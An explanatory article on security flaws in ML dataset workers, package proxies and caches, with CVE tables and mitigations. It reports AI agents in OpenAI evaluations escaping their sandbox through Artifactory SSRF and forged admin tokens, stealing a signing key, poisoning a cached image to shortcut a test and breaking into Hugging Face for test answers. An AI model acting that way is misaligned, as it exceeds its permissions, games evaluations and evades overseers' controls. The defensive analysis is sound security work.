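# Zero-day vulnerabilities in package caches and dataset-processing pipelines of machine-learning infrastructure

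## The parts of machine-learning infrastructure that handle outside files

Machine-learning infrastructure is the computers and services people use to store data, train models and share the results. Much of the material it handles comes from outside. Researchers download models and datasets that strangers have uploaded, and almost every program they write depends on packages, bundles of reusable code that other programmers publish on public sites called registries.

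Two kinds of service take in outside files for other users and machines. A model and dataset hub is a shared site, such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload and download models and datasets. Its dataset workers are server processes that open uploaded datasets to preview, convert or index them. A package proxy is an internal server that fetches packages from public registries for machines that are not allowed to contact those registries directly. The proxy keeps copies to serve later requests, and these copies make up the package cache.

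Following an ordinary request to each service shows where the risk lies. At each step, it helps to know whose data the machine trusts (acts on without checking) and which credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that prove an identity) it can access.

### From an uploaded dataset to a preview

When a user uploads a folder of files to Hugging Face, their computer also sends a token, a string of characters that stands in for a password. The hub uses the token to identify the account and check that it has permission to write there. This check doesn't establish whether the files are safe to open.

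Whenever a user creates, updates or deletes a dataset, the hub notifies a separate service, the dataset viewer, according to Hugging Face's *Developer guide*. On a creation or update, the viewer's web server adds a job to a queue in a database, so an upload alone is enough to start work on Hugging Face's machines. The web server trusts the hub's notification and needs access to the database, but at this point it has not touched the uploader's files.

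A dataset worker picks up the job. Hugging Face's *Server infrastructure* lists three kinds of worker. One finds the dataset's subsets and splits (the portions for training, testing and so on), another extracts the first 100 rows, and the third downloads the whole dataset, converts it to a column-based format called Parquet and publishes the result on the hub. All three run the platform's own code on data from outsiders. The viewer accepts images, speech, text and tables, so the worker needs software to read many formats, some of which hold more than plain values. A file can point to other files, and a dataset can carry settings that control how the loader assembles its rows. If a worker follows these pointers and settings without checking them, the uploader can direct part of its work. The intruders of July 2026 entered Hugging Face through flaws of this sort.

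The worker also needs more access than a preview might seem to require, because it writes to the database and shared storage and publishes converted files. Some of the data it reads is private. The viewer automatically converts public datasets under 5 GB, and Hugging Face's *Dataset viewer documentation* extends the feature to private datasets whose owners have a paid PRO or Enterprise account. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that a worker's environment, the settings a process receives when it starts, contained secrets and tokens. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the attack describes an agent using a worker's credential to fetch rows from a private dataset.

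Finally, when a visitor opens the dataset's page, the web server sends the stored preview without checking that it is faithful to the dataset. Preparing the preview in advance saves the visitor a wait, but if an uploader gets the worker to read one of the worker's own files, the preview can display that file to anyone who opens the page.

### Containers, pods, nodes and clusters

Hugging Face runs the viewer on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. A container is an isolated group of processes with its own view of files and the network. Containers on one machine normally share that machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, so their isolation depends on the kernel's security. Kubernetes starts and stops containers in groups of one or more, called pods. A node is a machine that runs pods, and a cluster is a set of nodes that Kubernetes manages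 together.

Credentials exist at each of these levels. A pod commonly has a service-account token that identifies it to the cluster. Administrators set the account's permissions, which can range from reading a single setting to creating pods anywhere in the cluster. A node in a commercial cloud can also query an instance metadata service, a local address that provides its settings and temporary credentials. Unless administrators block the route, a pod may be able to reach that address too and collect credentials meant for the node.

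Attackers who control one worker can look for a token that lets them reach other systems, which is called lateral movement. The standard remedy is least privilege, which means giving each process only the permissions its task needs. This is hard to apply to dataset workers because each job involves one dataset, but the same pool of workers serves the whole hub, so the permissions the pool needs are far too broad for any one job.

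### From a closed training job to an installed package

Operators often run training jobs and tests without internet access, so that faulty or hostile code cannot send data out or fetch things it should not have. Blocking all outgoing traffic, called egress, also breaks routine package installation, so operators usually compromise by using a package proxy.

Before July 2026, each run in OpenAI's research environment had its own isolated container. The containers fetched packages through internal services, including Artifactory, a package proxy made by JFrog. OpenAI says it used this arrangement to reduce direct contact with the outside and make installation more reliable.

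When a job in such a container needs a package, its installer sends the proxy the package's name and version, along with a credential the proxy accepts. In OpenAI's case, many workloads shared the same credential, so the credential alone did not identify which job sent a request.

The proxy looks in its cache and, if the package is missing, downloads it from the registry. JFrog's *Remote Repositories* explains that in Artifactory the cache for a public registry starts out empty and fills only as clients request packages. The proxy may hold a username and password, or an access token, for each registry it contacts, and some of those registries may be private. It trusts the registry to return the right file, although anyone can publish on many public registries. It also relies on details supplied by the client to work out what to fetch.

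At this step, a message from a closed network causes the proxy to connect to the open internet. A proxy that does not check destinations strictly enough may be vulnerable to server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker tricks a server into sending a request that the attacker could not send directly. The container still has no direct internet access, but the proxy can connect to the internet on its behalf.

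The proxy then stores the file and passes it to the container, which installs it. Installation can run code from the package, so the container's security depends on both the publisher and the proxy. When another job requests the same package, it receives the stored copy. By default, Artifactory keeps unused copies indefinitely. According to its documentation, users cannot place new files directly in this kind of cache, so the proxy's fetching code has to match each file with the right name. If that code is wrong, one client can influence what all the others install.

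### Zero-days, CVE numbers and severity scores

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system's rules should prevent. The most serious common outcome is remote code execution, in which an attacker makes someone else's machine run code the attacker chooses. A frequent cause is unsafe deserialization. Deserialization rebuilds objects that a program has saved as bytes, and in some formats this step can run code, so opening a malicious file can be enough to trigger the attack.

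A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists when an attacker first uses it. Once the maker publishes a fix, the flaw is known but remains unpatched on every machine that has not received the update. For example, when JFrog fixed the Artifactory flaws that OpenAI had reported, its cloud customers were already protected, but customers running their own servers had to upgrade.

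Publicly disclosed flaws usually receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which lets makers, customers and scanning tools refer to the same flaw. It consists of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. Approved organisations assign the numbers, including JFrog, which does so for flaws in its own products. Each JFrog advisory gives the flaw's severity, the type of weakness, and the affected and patched versions.

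A flaw gets a CVE number only after someone has found and reported it. CVE-2026-65616, an error in how Artifactory checked signatures when renewing access tokens, appeared in JFrog's list on 27 July 2026. Its description matches a flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited on 26 June. A scan for published CVE numbers could not have found the flaw during that month.

Severity ratings generally come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether another user must take part. It also reflects the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Scores below 4.0 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

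JFrog's list for 2026 illustrates the range:

| CVE number | Severity | What the flaw allows |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-82329 | Critical | Someone with network access but no account may gain administrator rights under the default configuration |
| CVE-2026-65616 | High | A user without administrator rights can obtain a signed administrator token |
| CVE-2026-66384 | Medium | A logged-in user may, under particular conditions, write data outside the intended cache location |

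Defenders should read these severity ratings with some care, because a base score describes a flaw on its own, in a typical installation. The medium-rated flaw in the table requires a login, but OpenAI's containers routinely received one. OpenAI found that its agents used this flaw to store their own container image (the packaged files from which a container starts) under a trusted name. Assessors also disagree about severity. JFrog's *Artifactory Fixed Security Vulnerabilities* lists CVE-2026-29145 as critical, with a note that JFrog considers it medium.

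### Why these services attract attackers

Most systems can improve their security by refusing outside input. Hubs and package proxies cannot refuse all of it, because their purpose is to accept files from strangers or fetch packages from outside. Their operators can still limit the formats and destinations they allow.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes AI platforms as "uniquely exposed" in the data-processing pipeline. "Uniquely" is probably too strong, since any website that converts uploaded pictures or documents faces a similar problem. Machine learning makes the problem worse because it uses many file formats and its tools were developed among researchers who often wanted datasets to include their own loading code. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, notes that Hugging Face's datasets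 library once ran such code, and that the company removed the option entirely only in July 2025.

Attackers gain more from compromising these services because many people depend on them. A worker that opens one user's dataset will soon open another's, and a malicious file in a package cache can reach everyone who later requests it. JFrog reports more than 7,000 customers, including a majority of the Fortune 100, so a single zero-day in its Artifactory software could be used against many organisations.

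The tokens a worker holds for private data, storage and the cluster are worth more to an attacker than the public dataset it is processing. A proxy is similarly valuable for its registry passwords and its connection to the internet. At Hugging Face, the intruders went from a worker to the node it ran on, gathered cloud and cluster credentials there, and moved on to several internal clusters.

### The July 2026 intrusion in outline

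Those intruders were OpenAI's own models, looking for the answers to a test. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a reported vulnerability into a working attack, on an internal research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off. The models worked as agents, able to run commands and pursue a task by themselves. Agents at OpenAI had already exploited Artifactory twice. By 26 May they had used an SSRF flaw to reach the internet, and on 26 June others obtained administrator credentials for the proxy. OpenAI took the compromised server offline on 5 July, blocked the vulnerable paths and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. From 8 July agents reached the internet again through a separate zero-day in Artifactory. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the test's solutions, collected credentials that others had left exposed online,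 and took over an outside application as a launching point. They entered Hugging Face through its dataset workers on 11 July and remained active there until 13 July, reaching nodes, clusters and private source code. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI connected it to its own tests on 20 July and made the link public the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

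## How a package proxy becomes a way out of a closed network

A package proxy sits between two networks that its operator wants to keep apart. The separation holds only if the proxy contacts nothing but approved registries and its ordinary users cannot take control of it. Both conditions depend on the proxy software, which is large and complicated. JFrog Artifactory and Sonatype Nexus Repository, for example, support many package formats, each with its own rules for naming, finding and unpacking files.

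### How a proxy handles a request

The proxy authenticates the client, looks up the requested repository, fetches the package if it isn't cached, parses its metadata (name, version, dependencies and so on) and responds to the client. Each step is prone to different kinds of flaws.

Authentication in Artifactory often relies on access tokens. A token is a short document that lists a user, an expiry date and a scope, which defines what the holder may do. The server signs the token with a private cryptographic key, so any later change to the text makes the signature invalid. When a client presents a token, the server has to check the signature, issuer, expiry date and scope. Skipping even one of these checks can let an attacker in. The official record for CVE-2026-42016, MITRE's *Incorrect authorization validation of user token in JFrog Artifactory allows Privilege Escalation* (2026), describes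 versions of Artifactory that checked the signature and issuer but not the scope, so a user with few rights could gain more. In CVE-2026-65616, the token-renewal flaw in JFrog's list, the server failed to check the signature correctly.

Next the proxy looks up the repository. In Artifactory, a remote repository is a configuration entry that links a local name to an outside registry. An administrator sets the registry's address, so a user who requests a package should not be able to choose where the proxy fetches it. In CVE-2026-70551, which JFrog published in August 2026, a user with permission to read a remote repository of source code could replace that address. Other flaws at this step involve missing permission checks. For example, CVE-2026-65922 let a user with limited repository rights write to restricted internal metadata.

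SSRF occurs when the proxy fetches the package. It would be easy to prevent if every download address came from the administrator's settings, but in many formats the metadata contains the file addresses, and the proxy has to check whether it should follow them. The code for this check differs between formats, which probably explains why JFrog had to fix similar mistakes repeatedly. In July 2026, JFrog published SSRF flaws in Artifactory's handling of Terraform, Ansible and Cargo packages, and another in its validation of certain web addresses. It published two more in August.

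In many web applications, an attacker who exploits server-side request forgery (SSRF) can make the server send a request but cannot see the reply. A package proxy, however, is designed to pass on what it fetches. Any logged-in user could make Artifactory contact arbitrary destinations and receive the content that came back, according to *Artifactory Terraform Remote Repo SSRF (CVE-2026-65924)* (2026) from the vulnerability tracker stack.watch. For a container in a closed network, that amounts to an internet connection. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, warns in *CVE-2026-65618* (2026) that an address-validation flaw of the same kind could also expose internal services and cached responses.

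JFrog fixed the Terraform flaw by rejecting outside addresses unless an administrator has allowed them. JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* warns that some legitimate downloads may fail until an administrator allows their addresses. Those failures are acceptable for a server whose main security task is to control where requests go.

Parsing creates two further risks. A package is usually an archive, a single file that contains other files and their names. A name can include steps up the directory tree, and if the proxy does not check where the resulting path leads, it writes the file outside the intended folder. MITRE's *Potential path traversal leading to unauthorized file writes* (2026) describes this error, called path traversal, in CVE-2026-65921. Metadata can also contain serialized objects, and deserializing them unsafely can run an attacker's code on the proxy.

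Artifactory, a package proxy, lets administrators extend the server with plugins, which are Groovy scripts that run inside it. An attacker with administrator rights may therefore not need another vulnerability to run code there.

### The attacks on OpenAI's Artifactory

OpenAI's containers shared an Artifactory credential meant for installing packages. OpenAI calls it a reader credential in its timeline, but agents used it to store files on the server without exploiting any vulnerability, so every container that held it could do the same. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) appears to refer to this credential as "an upload credential left behind".

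On 8 May an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It attempted SSRF against Artifactory, one of the few services it could reach. The attempt failed, but in the process the agent wrote a file to the server, which a job that only needed to download packages should not have been able to do.

On 26 May, agents succeeded in getting Artifactory to accept a destination it should have rejected, which let containers without internet access send requests to outside hosts through it. On 12 June, a request reached Artifactory's own programming interface through the loopback address, which a machine uses to contact itself. The reply contained only version information, but it showed that the proxy would send requests to itself on a user's behalf. This is dangerous because software often trusts requests from its own machine more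 than requests from elsewhere.

On 26 June the agents, which until then had only used the server's connection, took over the server itself. Artifactory still had an old endpoint (an address where a program accepts requests) for renewing tokens. An agent used the shared credential to get a genuine refresh token, which can be exchanged for a new access token. It sent this to the endpoint with an access token it had forged to show administrator rights. Artifactory should have rejected the forged token because its signature was invalid, but it returned an administrator token with a valid signature.

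Within 22 minutes, agents had created two accounts with administrator rights. They downloaded a Groovy plugin that evening and first ran one on 29 June, which let them execute commands with the permissions of the Artifactory service. One faulty signature check led to lasting remote code execution because the server accepted new plugins over the network from anyone with administrator rights. JFrog turned off remote plugin deployment by default in version 7.161.24, released on 5 September, but plugins already on the server's disk still work.

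OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July and brought a rebuilt one online early the next morning. It blocked the vulnerable token routes, removed the shared credential from new workloads and restricted the types of request that agents could send. These measures addressed the specific methods used in the June attack, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. But the new server still ran Artifactory, was connected to the internet and contained flaws that neither company knew about.

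At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 35 hours after those failed attempts, an agent loaded a public bug-tracking page for an open-source project. OpenAI does not name the faulty check behind this zero-day, but it says agents used Artifactory's fetching functions to make requests their sandboxes could not make directly. The proxy was therefore again accepting destinations it should have refused.

On 9 July, an agent that had already gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it, but it then got out through Artifactory. On the same day, agents reached the token service through Artifactory's web interface, a route the rebuild had not closed, and obtained anonymous access tokens valid for a year. Their later attempts to gain administrator rights failed, which suggests that the rebuild had closed the June route.

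The agents regained administrator rights on 13 July through RubyGems, the package system for the Ruby programming language. They placed a Ruby package on an outside storage account and got Artifactory to fetch and cache it. When Artifactory processed the package's dependency data, it rebuilt the stored objects before checking that they were safe, with no sandbox to contain any code that ran. This let the agents run code on the server and read the private key it used to sign tokens. They used the key to forge an administrator token, which Artifactory accepted.

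OpenAI gives no CVE number for the RubyGems flaw. JFrog's release of 27 July fixed CVE-2026-65617, which has a very similar description. The same release fixed another deserialization flaw, which only privileged users could exploit, so the similarity is not enough to identify the flaw the agents used.

### What a stolen signing key allows

A stolen password gives an attacker one account. Its owner can change the password, an administrator can disable the account, and the server can require a second proof of identity at login. An attacker with a stolen signing key can skip the login and write a token for any user, with any rights and expiry date, and the server will accept it because the signature is genuine. The attacker can do this on another machine, so the server may have no record of issuing the token. Deleting accounts or cancelling known tokens does not solve the problem. The operator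 has to replace the key and stop accepting tokens signed with the old one, which also cuts off legitimate users until they get new tokens.

On 19 July, six days after the theft, agents running a different internal model found the stolen key material in parts of the Artifactory cache that anyone could read without logging in. The key was encrypted, but the earlier agents had also left the material needed to decrypt it there, along with code for forging tokens. The new agents made themselves a new administrator token. OpenAI points out that they could generate new credentials whenever they wanted, so they did not need to keep hidden software running on the server.

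### The vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI

JFrog's release notes for version 7.161.15, released in July, list nine numbered vulnerabilities but do not name who found them. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counted eight credited to OpenAI staff, and ToolsLib (2026) reports that the news site BleepingComputer also counted eight. The table below lists all nine, one of which may have been found by someone outside OpenAI.

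The table also includes three flaws from outside that list. The official record for CVE-2026-42016 names an OpenAI employee as the finder. The other two flaws come from JFrog's August release. Lutra Security's field guide, which reproduces CVE records, lists OpenAI as the finder of CVE-2026-68759, and Lutra Security's *Private Release Bundle versions may be disclosed under specific configurations* (2026) names an OpenAI employee as the finder of CVE-2026-65926. The July scores come from the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre, NCSC-NL (2026).

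| CVE number | Type of flaw | Score | What the attacker needs | Fixed versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-65617 | Unsafe deserialization of Ruby packages | 8.8 | Low-privilege account and a particular repository configuration | 7.146.34, 7.161.15 |
| CVE-2026-65921 | Path traversal when unpacking archives | 8.8 | Low-privilege account | 7.146.34, 7.161.15 |
| CVE-2026-66014 | Weak authentication of internal requests | 8.8 | Low-privilege account, under specific conditions | 7.146.34, 7.161.15 |
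| CVE-2026-42016 | No check of token scope | 8.1 | Low-privilege account | 7.133.11 |
| CVE-2026-66015 | Extra token scope gained through a username | 7.2 | High-privilege account that an administrator has set up | 7.146.34, 7.161.15 |
| CVE-2026-68759 | Faulty signature check | 7.2 | Valid integration credential | 7.146.35, 7.161.16 |
| CVE-2026-65922 | Missing permission check on internal metadata | 7.1 | Account with limited repository rights | 7.146.34, 7.161.15 |
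| CVE-2026-65923 | SSRF through Ansible repositories | 6.8 | Low-privilege account; a more difficult attack | 7.146.34, 7.161.15 |
| CVE-2026-65924 | SSRF through Terraform repositories | 6.5 | Any account, or none if anonymous access is on | 7.146.34, 7.161.15 |
| CVE-2026-65925 | SSRF through Cargo repositories | 6.5 | Read access to a Cargo remote repository | 7.146.34, 7.161.15 |
| CVE-2026-66018 | Exposure of build secrets | 6.5 | Read access to builds | 7.146.34, 7.161.15 |
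| CVE-2026-65926 | Disclosure of private release names and versions | 3.1 | The bundle's name, plus a low-privilege account or anonymous access | 7.146.35, 7.161.16 |

JFrog also patched older branches of Artifactory for most of the July flaws.

The agents did not necessarily use everything on this list of OpenAI's findings. NCSC-NL, however, states that an OpenAI model exploited the thirteen Artifactory flaws published on 27 July as zero-days to reach the internet. The CVE records cast doubt on that. JFrog reserved the number CVE-2026-42016 on 23 April, a month before the agents first got out, so it probably already knew of that flaw. In the records for CVE-2026-42016 and CVE-2026-65921, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no exploitation of either flaw on the day of publication, though it may have had only public information at that point.

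The substitution of a cached container image through CVE-2026-66384 is the only event involving the Artifactory flaws that OpenAI links to a CVE number. OpenAI did not find every flaw that JFrog fixed that summer. Lutra Security's *Potential insecure deserialization in JFrog Artifactory* (2026) credits CVE-2026-68756 to a researcher working with Claude and Anthropic.

The severity scores probably understate the danger of SSRF in a closed network. Most of the SSRF flaws score 6.5, or medium, although SSRF first gave OpenAI's agents their way out. The scores are this low partly because NCSC-NL's advisory marks scope, the CVSS setting for whether damage extends beyond the vulnerable system, as unchanged for all thirteen July flaws. That is reasonable for an ordinary installation, but where the proxy helps enforce a network boundary, a flaw that lets containers cross it affects more than the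 proxy. Marking scope as changed for the Terraform and Cargo flaws raises their scores from 6.5 to 7.7, or high.

### Anonymous Access and the shared credential

In its notice for version 7.161.15, JFrog warns that several of the flaws could be chained into a critical attack if Anonymous Access is enabled. This setting, which lets people use Artifactory without logging in, is off by default, and JFrog advises against using it in production. The notice fairly describes the risk from outsiders who have no account.

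OpenAI's containers already had an account. According to NCSC-NL, a low-privilege login is enough to exploit twelve of the thirteen July flaws. The exception is CVE-2026-66015, which depends on how an administrator has provisioned the account, according to *CVE-2026-66015 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. An agent with the shared credential could therefore do at least as much as an anonymous visitor, and could also store files. The takeover of 26 June started from that credential, and no step that OpenAI describes required Anonymous Access. JFrog's condition offers little protection to an operator that gives a login to every container running untrusted code.

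What happened after the rebuild is less clear. OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new workloads, yet its timeline shows agents querying the token service anonymously on 8 July. The new server may have allowed anonymous access, or the agents may have found a way around a setting that disabled it. OpenAI does not say which. Some versions of Artifactory had a flaw that, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42018* (2026), could give an anonymous-user token to someone who had not logged in, even with anonymous access disabled.

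An attacker needs no account to exploit CVE-2026-82329, the critical flaw that JFrog published on 28 August, so keeping the default setting did not protect against it either. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) cites reports of attackers exploiting the flaw, and CISA added it to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September.

### Earlier flaws of the same kinds

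Human researchers had found similar flaws in Artifactory years before. In May 2022 JFrog published CVE-2022-0573, a deserialization flaw that let a user with few privileges run code because the server did not properly validate an object the user supplied. CVE-2023-42661, published in March 2024, allowed an authenticated user to write files to the server and possibly run code, again because of poor validation. CVE-2024-4142, published two months later, was an error in how Artifactory created tokens. It could give administrator access to a low-privilege user, or to an anonymous one where anonymous access was enabled. Matthias Kaiser of Apple reported both flaws published in 2024.

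JFrog fixed each of these flaws, but by 2026 the same kinds of error had turned up in other parts of Artifactory. This suggests that operators should expect more zero-days in software of this size and plan for an attacker to exploit one successfully. It does not show that Artifactory is less secure than its competitors, since a company that publishes its flaws openly will have a longer list of them.

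### Limiting what a compromised proxy can do

The shared credential is the easiest thing to change. Each job can have its own short-lived token with read-only access to just the repositories it needs. JFrog made this simpler in version 7.173.8, released on 26 October 2026, which lets administrators use a single rule to give automated jobs short-lived access to specific repositories. These tokens would have stopped jobs from storing files and helped responders identify the responsible job and cut it off. They would not by themselves have stopped the June attack, because a low-privilege account was enough to start it.

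Operators can also remove package formats they do not use, since each one leaves extra parsing code within an attacker's reach. A training job that installs only Python packages, for example, does not need a proxy that processes Ruby packages. NCSC-NL's advisory notes that CVE-2026-65617 affects only specific repository configurations, so removing an unneeded repository can sometimes remove the exposure before anyone knows about the flaw.

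A firewall outside the proxy should limit the destinations that the fetching step can reach, so that the proxy's own address checks are not the only barrier. The list of permitted destinations has to be short, because a permitted site that accepts public uploads can still supply a hostile package, as the outside storage account did on 13 July.

The signing key needs separate protection. OpenAI's agents could copy it because code running inside Artifactory could read it. If a separate service or hardware device holds the key and only returns signatures, an attacker who takes over the proxy may still request forged tokens, but loses that ability once the operator shuts them out.

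## How a package cache comes to serve the wrong file

A package cache works like a two-column table. One column holds keys, which the proxy builds from request details such as a package's name and version. The other holds the stored bytes that the proxy returns whenever a request produces the matching key. For container images, the key often includes a tag, a readable label that the publisher can move from one image to another.

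A proxy can safely reuse a stored file only if the key it stores the file under identifies the file's source. If the proxy stores an outsider's file under a trusted publisher's name, everyone who asks for the trusted file gets the outsider's. Security researchers call this cache poisoning. The proxy delivers the file in response to the victims' routine requests, so the attacker does not have to break into the publisher's account or contact the victims.

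### One request read in two ways

A proxy uses each request to determine a file's place in the cache and the address to fetch it from. If separate code does these two jobs, an unusual request can produce one package name for the cache and another for the registry. An attacker who finds such a request can make the proxy fetch one package's file and store it under another package's name.

CVE-2026-66384, the Artifactory flaw behind the container-image substitution at OpenAI, is an error of this kind. From 9 July 2026, agents uploaded their own image to an account on an outside storage service, including its manifest, which lists the image's parts, and its layers, which hold the files. One agent then sent Artifactory a crafted request that made it fetch the image from that account and cache it under the name of a trusted image from CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tests.

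The agent's test required it to break into a target container, and it tried to take a shortcut by substituting its own image in the cache. If OpenAI's system had created or restarted the container after the substitution, the container could have started from that image and run the agent's code. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution succeeded but found no evidence that any job pulled or ran the image.

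JFrog published the flaw on 12 August and fixed it in versions 7.146.35 and 7.161.16. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) gives it a score of 5.3, or medium, because the attack is difficult, requires a login and harms only the integrity of data. As with the SSRF flaws, the score leaves out damage beyond Artifactory, but counting that damage raises it only to 6.3, still medium. Even so, CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 27 August and set 10 September as the deadline for action, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-66384*. The listing could be based on OpenAI's own account of the July attack.

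Artifactory had a very similar flaw, CVE-2024-6915, two years earlier. GitHub's *Attacks on Maven proxy repositories* describes research GitHub presented in November 2024 on servers that store packages for Java and other languages. Artifactory took the package name from one part of the requested address but sent the whole address to the outside registry. Some registries simplify an address before they look up the file, and the simplified address could lead to a different package. Artifactory then saved that package under the name it had taken from the original address.

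GitHub's researcher demonstrated the flaw with two harmless JavaScript packages, one that checks whether a number is even and one that checks whether it is odd. After the attack, a request for the first package returned the description file of the second. The installer displayed a warning that the names did not match, but still downloaded and ran the wrong package.

The attack worked only if the outside registry simplified addresses in a particular way. In GitHub's tests, the public registries for JavaScript packages and Docker images did this, but PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, did not. A machine-learning platform was therefore probably more exposed through its container images than through its Python packages. JFrog rated the flaw critical and fixed it on 5 August 2024. GitHub Security Lab (2024) notes that it affected only Artifactory servers with at least one proxy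 repository, but that includes any server used as a package proxy.

The same research found name confusion in Nexus Repository 2, as in JFrog's Artifactory. An attacker could use it to place an outside file among the Nexus server's internal records and eventually run code.

An attacker can also change a package's metadata, which tells the installer where to find the file and what checksum to expect, without changing the package itself. Oligo Security reported such a flaw in Artifactory to its maker, JFrog, on 25 June 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Artifactory accepted a request header from outside clients without verifying it, which let a user with few privileges poison metadata in the shared cache. The flaw, CVE-2026-69106, has a severity score of 8.8. JFrog published it on the same day as CVE-2026-69105, which might let someone without an account get untrusted package content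 into the cache.

The most direct fix for these flaws is to parse each request once, reject anything ambiguous, and use the result for both the cache key and the outgoing address. The proxy can also record the address that finally supplied the file, and refuse to store the file if that address does not belong to the package named in the key.

### Malicious releases from the genuine source

A cache can spread malware even when every file matches its source, because an attacker may have taken over the source. This happened in March 2026 to LiteLLM, a widely used Python package that lets programs call many language models through a common interface.

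PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack on LiteLLM to Trivy, a security scanner used in its build process. A compromise of Trivy exposed a token for publishing LiteLLM releases, and on 24 March the attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Both contained code that searched for cloud keys, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and other credentials and sent them to the attackers. Users downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times before PyPI quarantined them. PyPI received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and acted on it 1 hour 12 minutes later.

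The download count supports PyPI's exposure figure of 2 hours 32 minutes rather than the roughly 40 minutes that LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so 40 minutes would produce only 68,000 installs, even if every one were a bad version.

The number of compromised machines could be much lower than the number of downloads, because automated builds may download a package many times a day and security companies download new releases to examine them. It could also be higher, because a package proxy downloads a file once and may pass it to hundreds of machines, and PyPI counts only the proxy's download.

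Caches also slow the clean-up. When PyPI removes a release, copies remain in private caches, and a job that requests that exact version can still receive it. Since Artifactory keeps unused copies indefinitely by default, its operators have to find and delete the bad version themselves.

The Go programming language's installer normally fetches packages, which Go calls modules, through a public proxy that Google runs. The proxy stores an openly licensed module the first time anyone requests it and returns that copy from then on, even if the author deletes the original (Google, 2023).

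*Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025) describes how an attacker exploited this. The attacker published a module whose name closely resembled that of BoltDB, a database that 8,367 other packages depend on. The module contained a backdoor that let the attacker run commands on any machine using the module. Google's proxy cached the malicious version in November 2021. The attacker then pointed the version label in the public source repository to clean code, so anyone who reviewed the source found nothing wrong. Google's proxy was still serving the backdoored copy when Boychenko published the finding in February 2025. Go's vulnerability database now lists the module as malicious.

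The proxy had worked as designed. Boychenko argues that fixed copies are still a net benefit because they prevent an attacker who takes over a good module from quietly replacing versions already in use. That is right, but the public source may no longer match the file the proxy serves, so reviewers have to examine the served file.

### Internal and public packages with the same name

Organisations often keep packages they write for their own use on an internal registry. If an outsider publishes a package with the same name on a public registry, an installer that searches both registries may choose the outsider's package, often because it has a higher version number. This is called dependency confusion. The cache key contains the package's name and version but not which registry it should come from.

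The best-known case in machine learning involved PyTorch, a library for building and training models. In December 2022, people who installed its nightly test version received a malicious package called torchtriton. PyTorch distributed a genuine package of that name from its own registry, but an attacker had registered the name on PyPI, and the installer gave the PyPI copy priority. The malicious copy contained everything in the original, so nothing appeared to be broken, but it also ran a program that could read environment variables, host names and login information.

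Many package proxies combine internal and public packages behind a single address, so the proxy's settings determine which source takes priority. If the proxy offers the highest version it can find, a public package can replace an internal one of the same name for every client that uses the proxy. Administrators should reserve internal names so that the proxy never looks them up on a public registry.

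Mixing several public registries carries a similar risk, since the same package name may belong to a different person on each. Sonatype recommends using a repository manager to control which registries builds can draw on. It sells one, Nexus Repository, but the advice is sound as long as someone maintains the list of allowed registries.

### Build caches that untrusted jobs can write to

A build cache stores the results of earlier build steps so that later builds can reuse them. It stores each result under a key that typically describes the step's inputs, such as the list of dependencies, but not who ran the step. If an untrusted job and a trusted job share the cache, the untrusted job can store a malicious result under a key that the trusted job will look up.

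The untrusted job often comes from a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can submit to an open-source project. Many projects build and test these changes automatically. Nx's *Build Cache Poisoning via Untrusted Pull Requests* points out that protecting the cache's storage and network connections does not help, because the result is already malicious when the build sends it to the cache to be stored and delivered.

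*The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (2024) describes cache poisoning in GitHub Actions, a service that builds and publishes software automatically. Its author poisoned the cache of Angular, a popular web framework, and showed that this could give an attacker access to the keys for publishing Angular's website.

In December 2024 an attacker used this route against Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) found that the attacker had targeted the GitHub Actions cache used during the build. The project's normal publishing process then released two infected versions. Days later the attacker published two more with an old PyPI token that the project had never revoked. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the first version stayed online for about 12 hours, the second for one hour and the third for about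 eight.

### Estimating the effect of a waiting period

The number of bad installs depends mainly on how often machines request the newest version and how long the bad release remains available. A waiting period, also called a dependency cooldown, makes the installer ignore any release younger than a set age. With *r* requests per hour, *T* hours until removal and a waiting period of *w* hours, the expected numbers are:

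- without a waiting period, *r* × *T*
- with a waiting period, *r* × (*T* − *w*), or zero if the removal comes before the wait ends

Suppose an organisation's machines request the newest version of a package 200 times an hour, and no newer release replaces the bad one. This figure and those in the table are invented.

| Time until removal | Bad installs without a wait | Bad installs with a three-day wait |
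|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 200 × 3 = 600 | 0 |
| 10 days (240 hours) | 200 × 240 = 48,000 | 200 × 168 = 33,600 |

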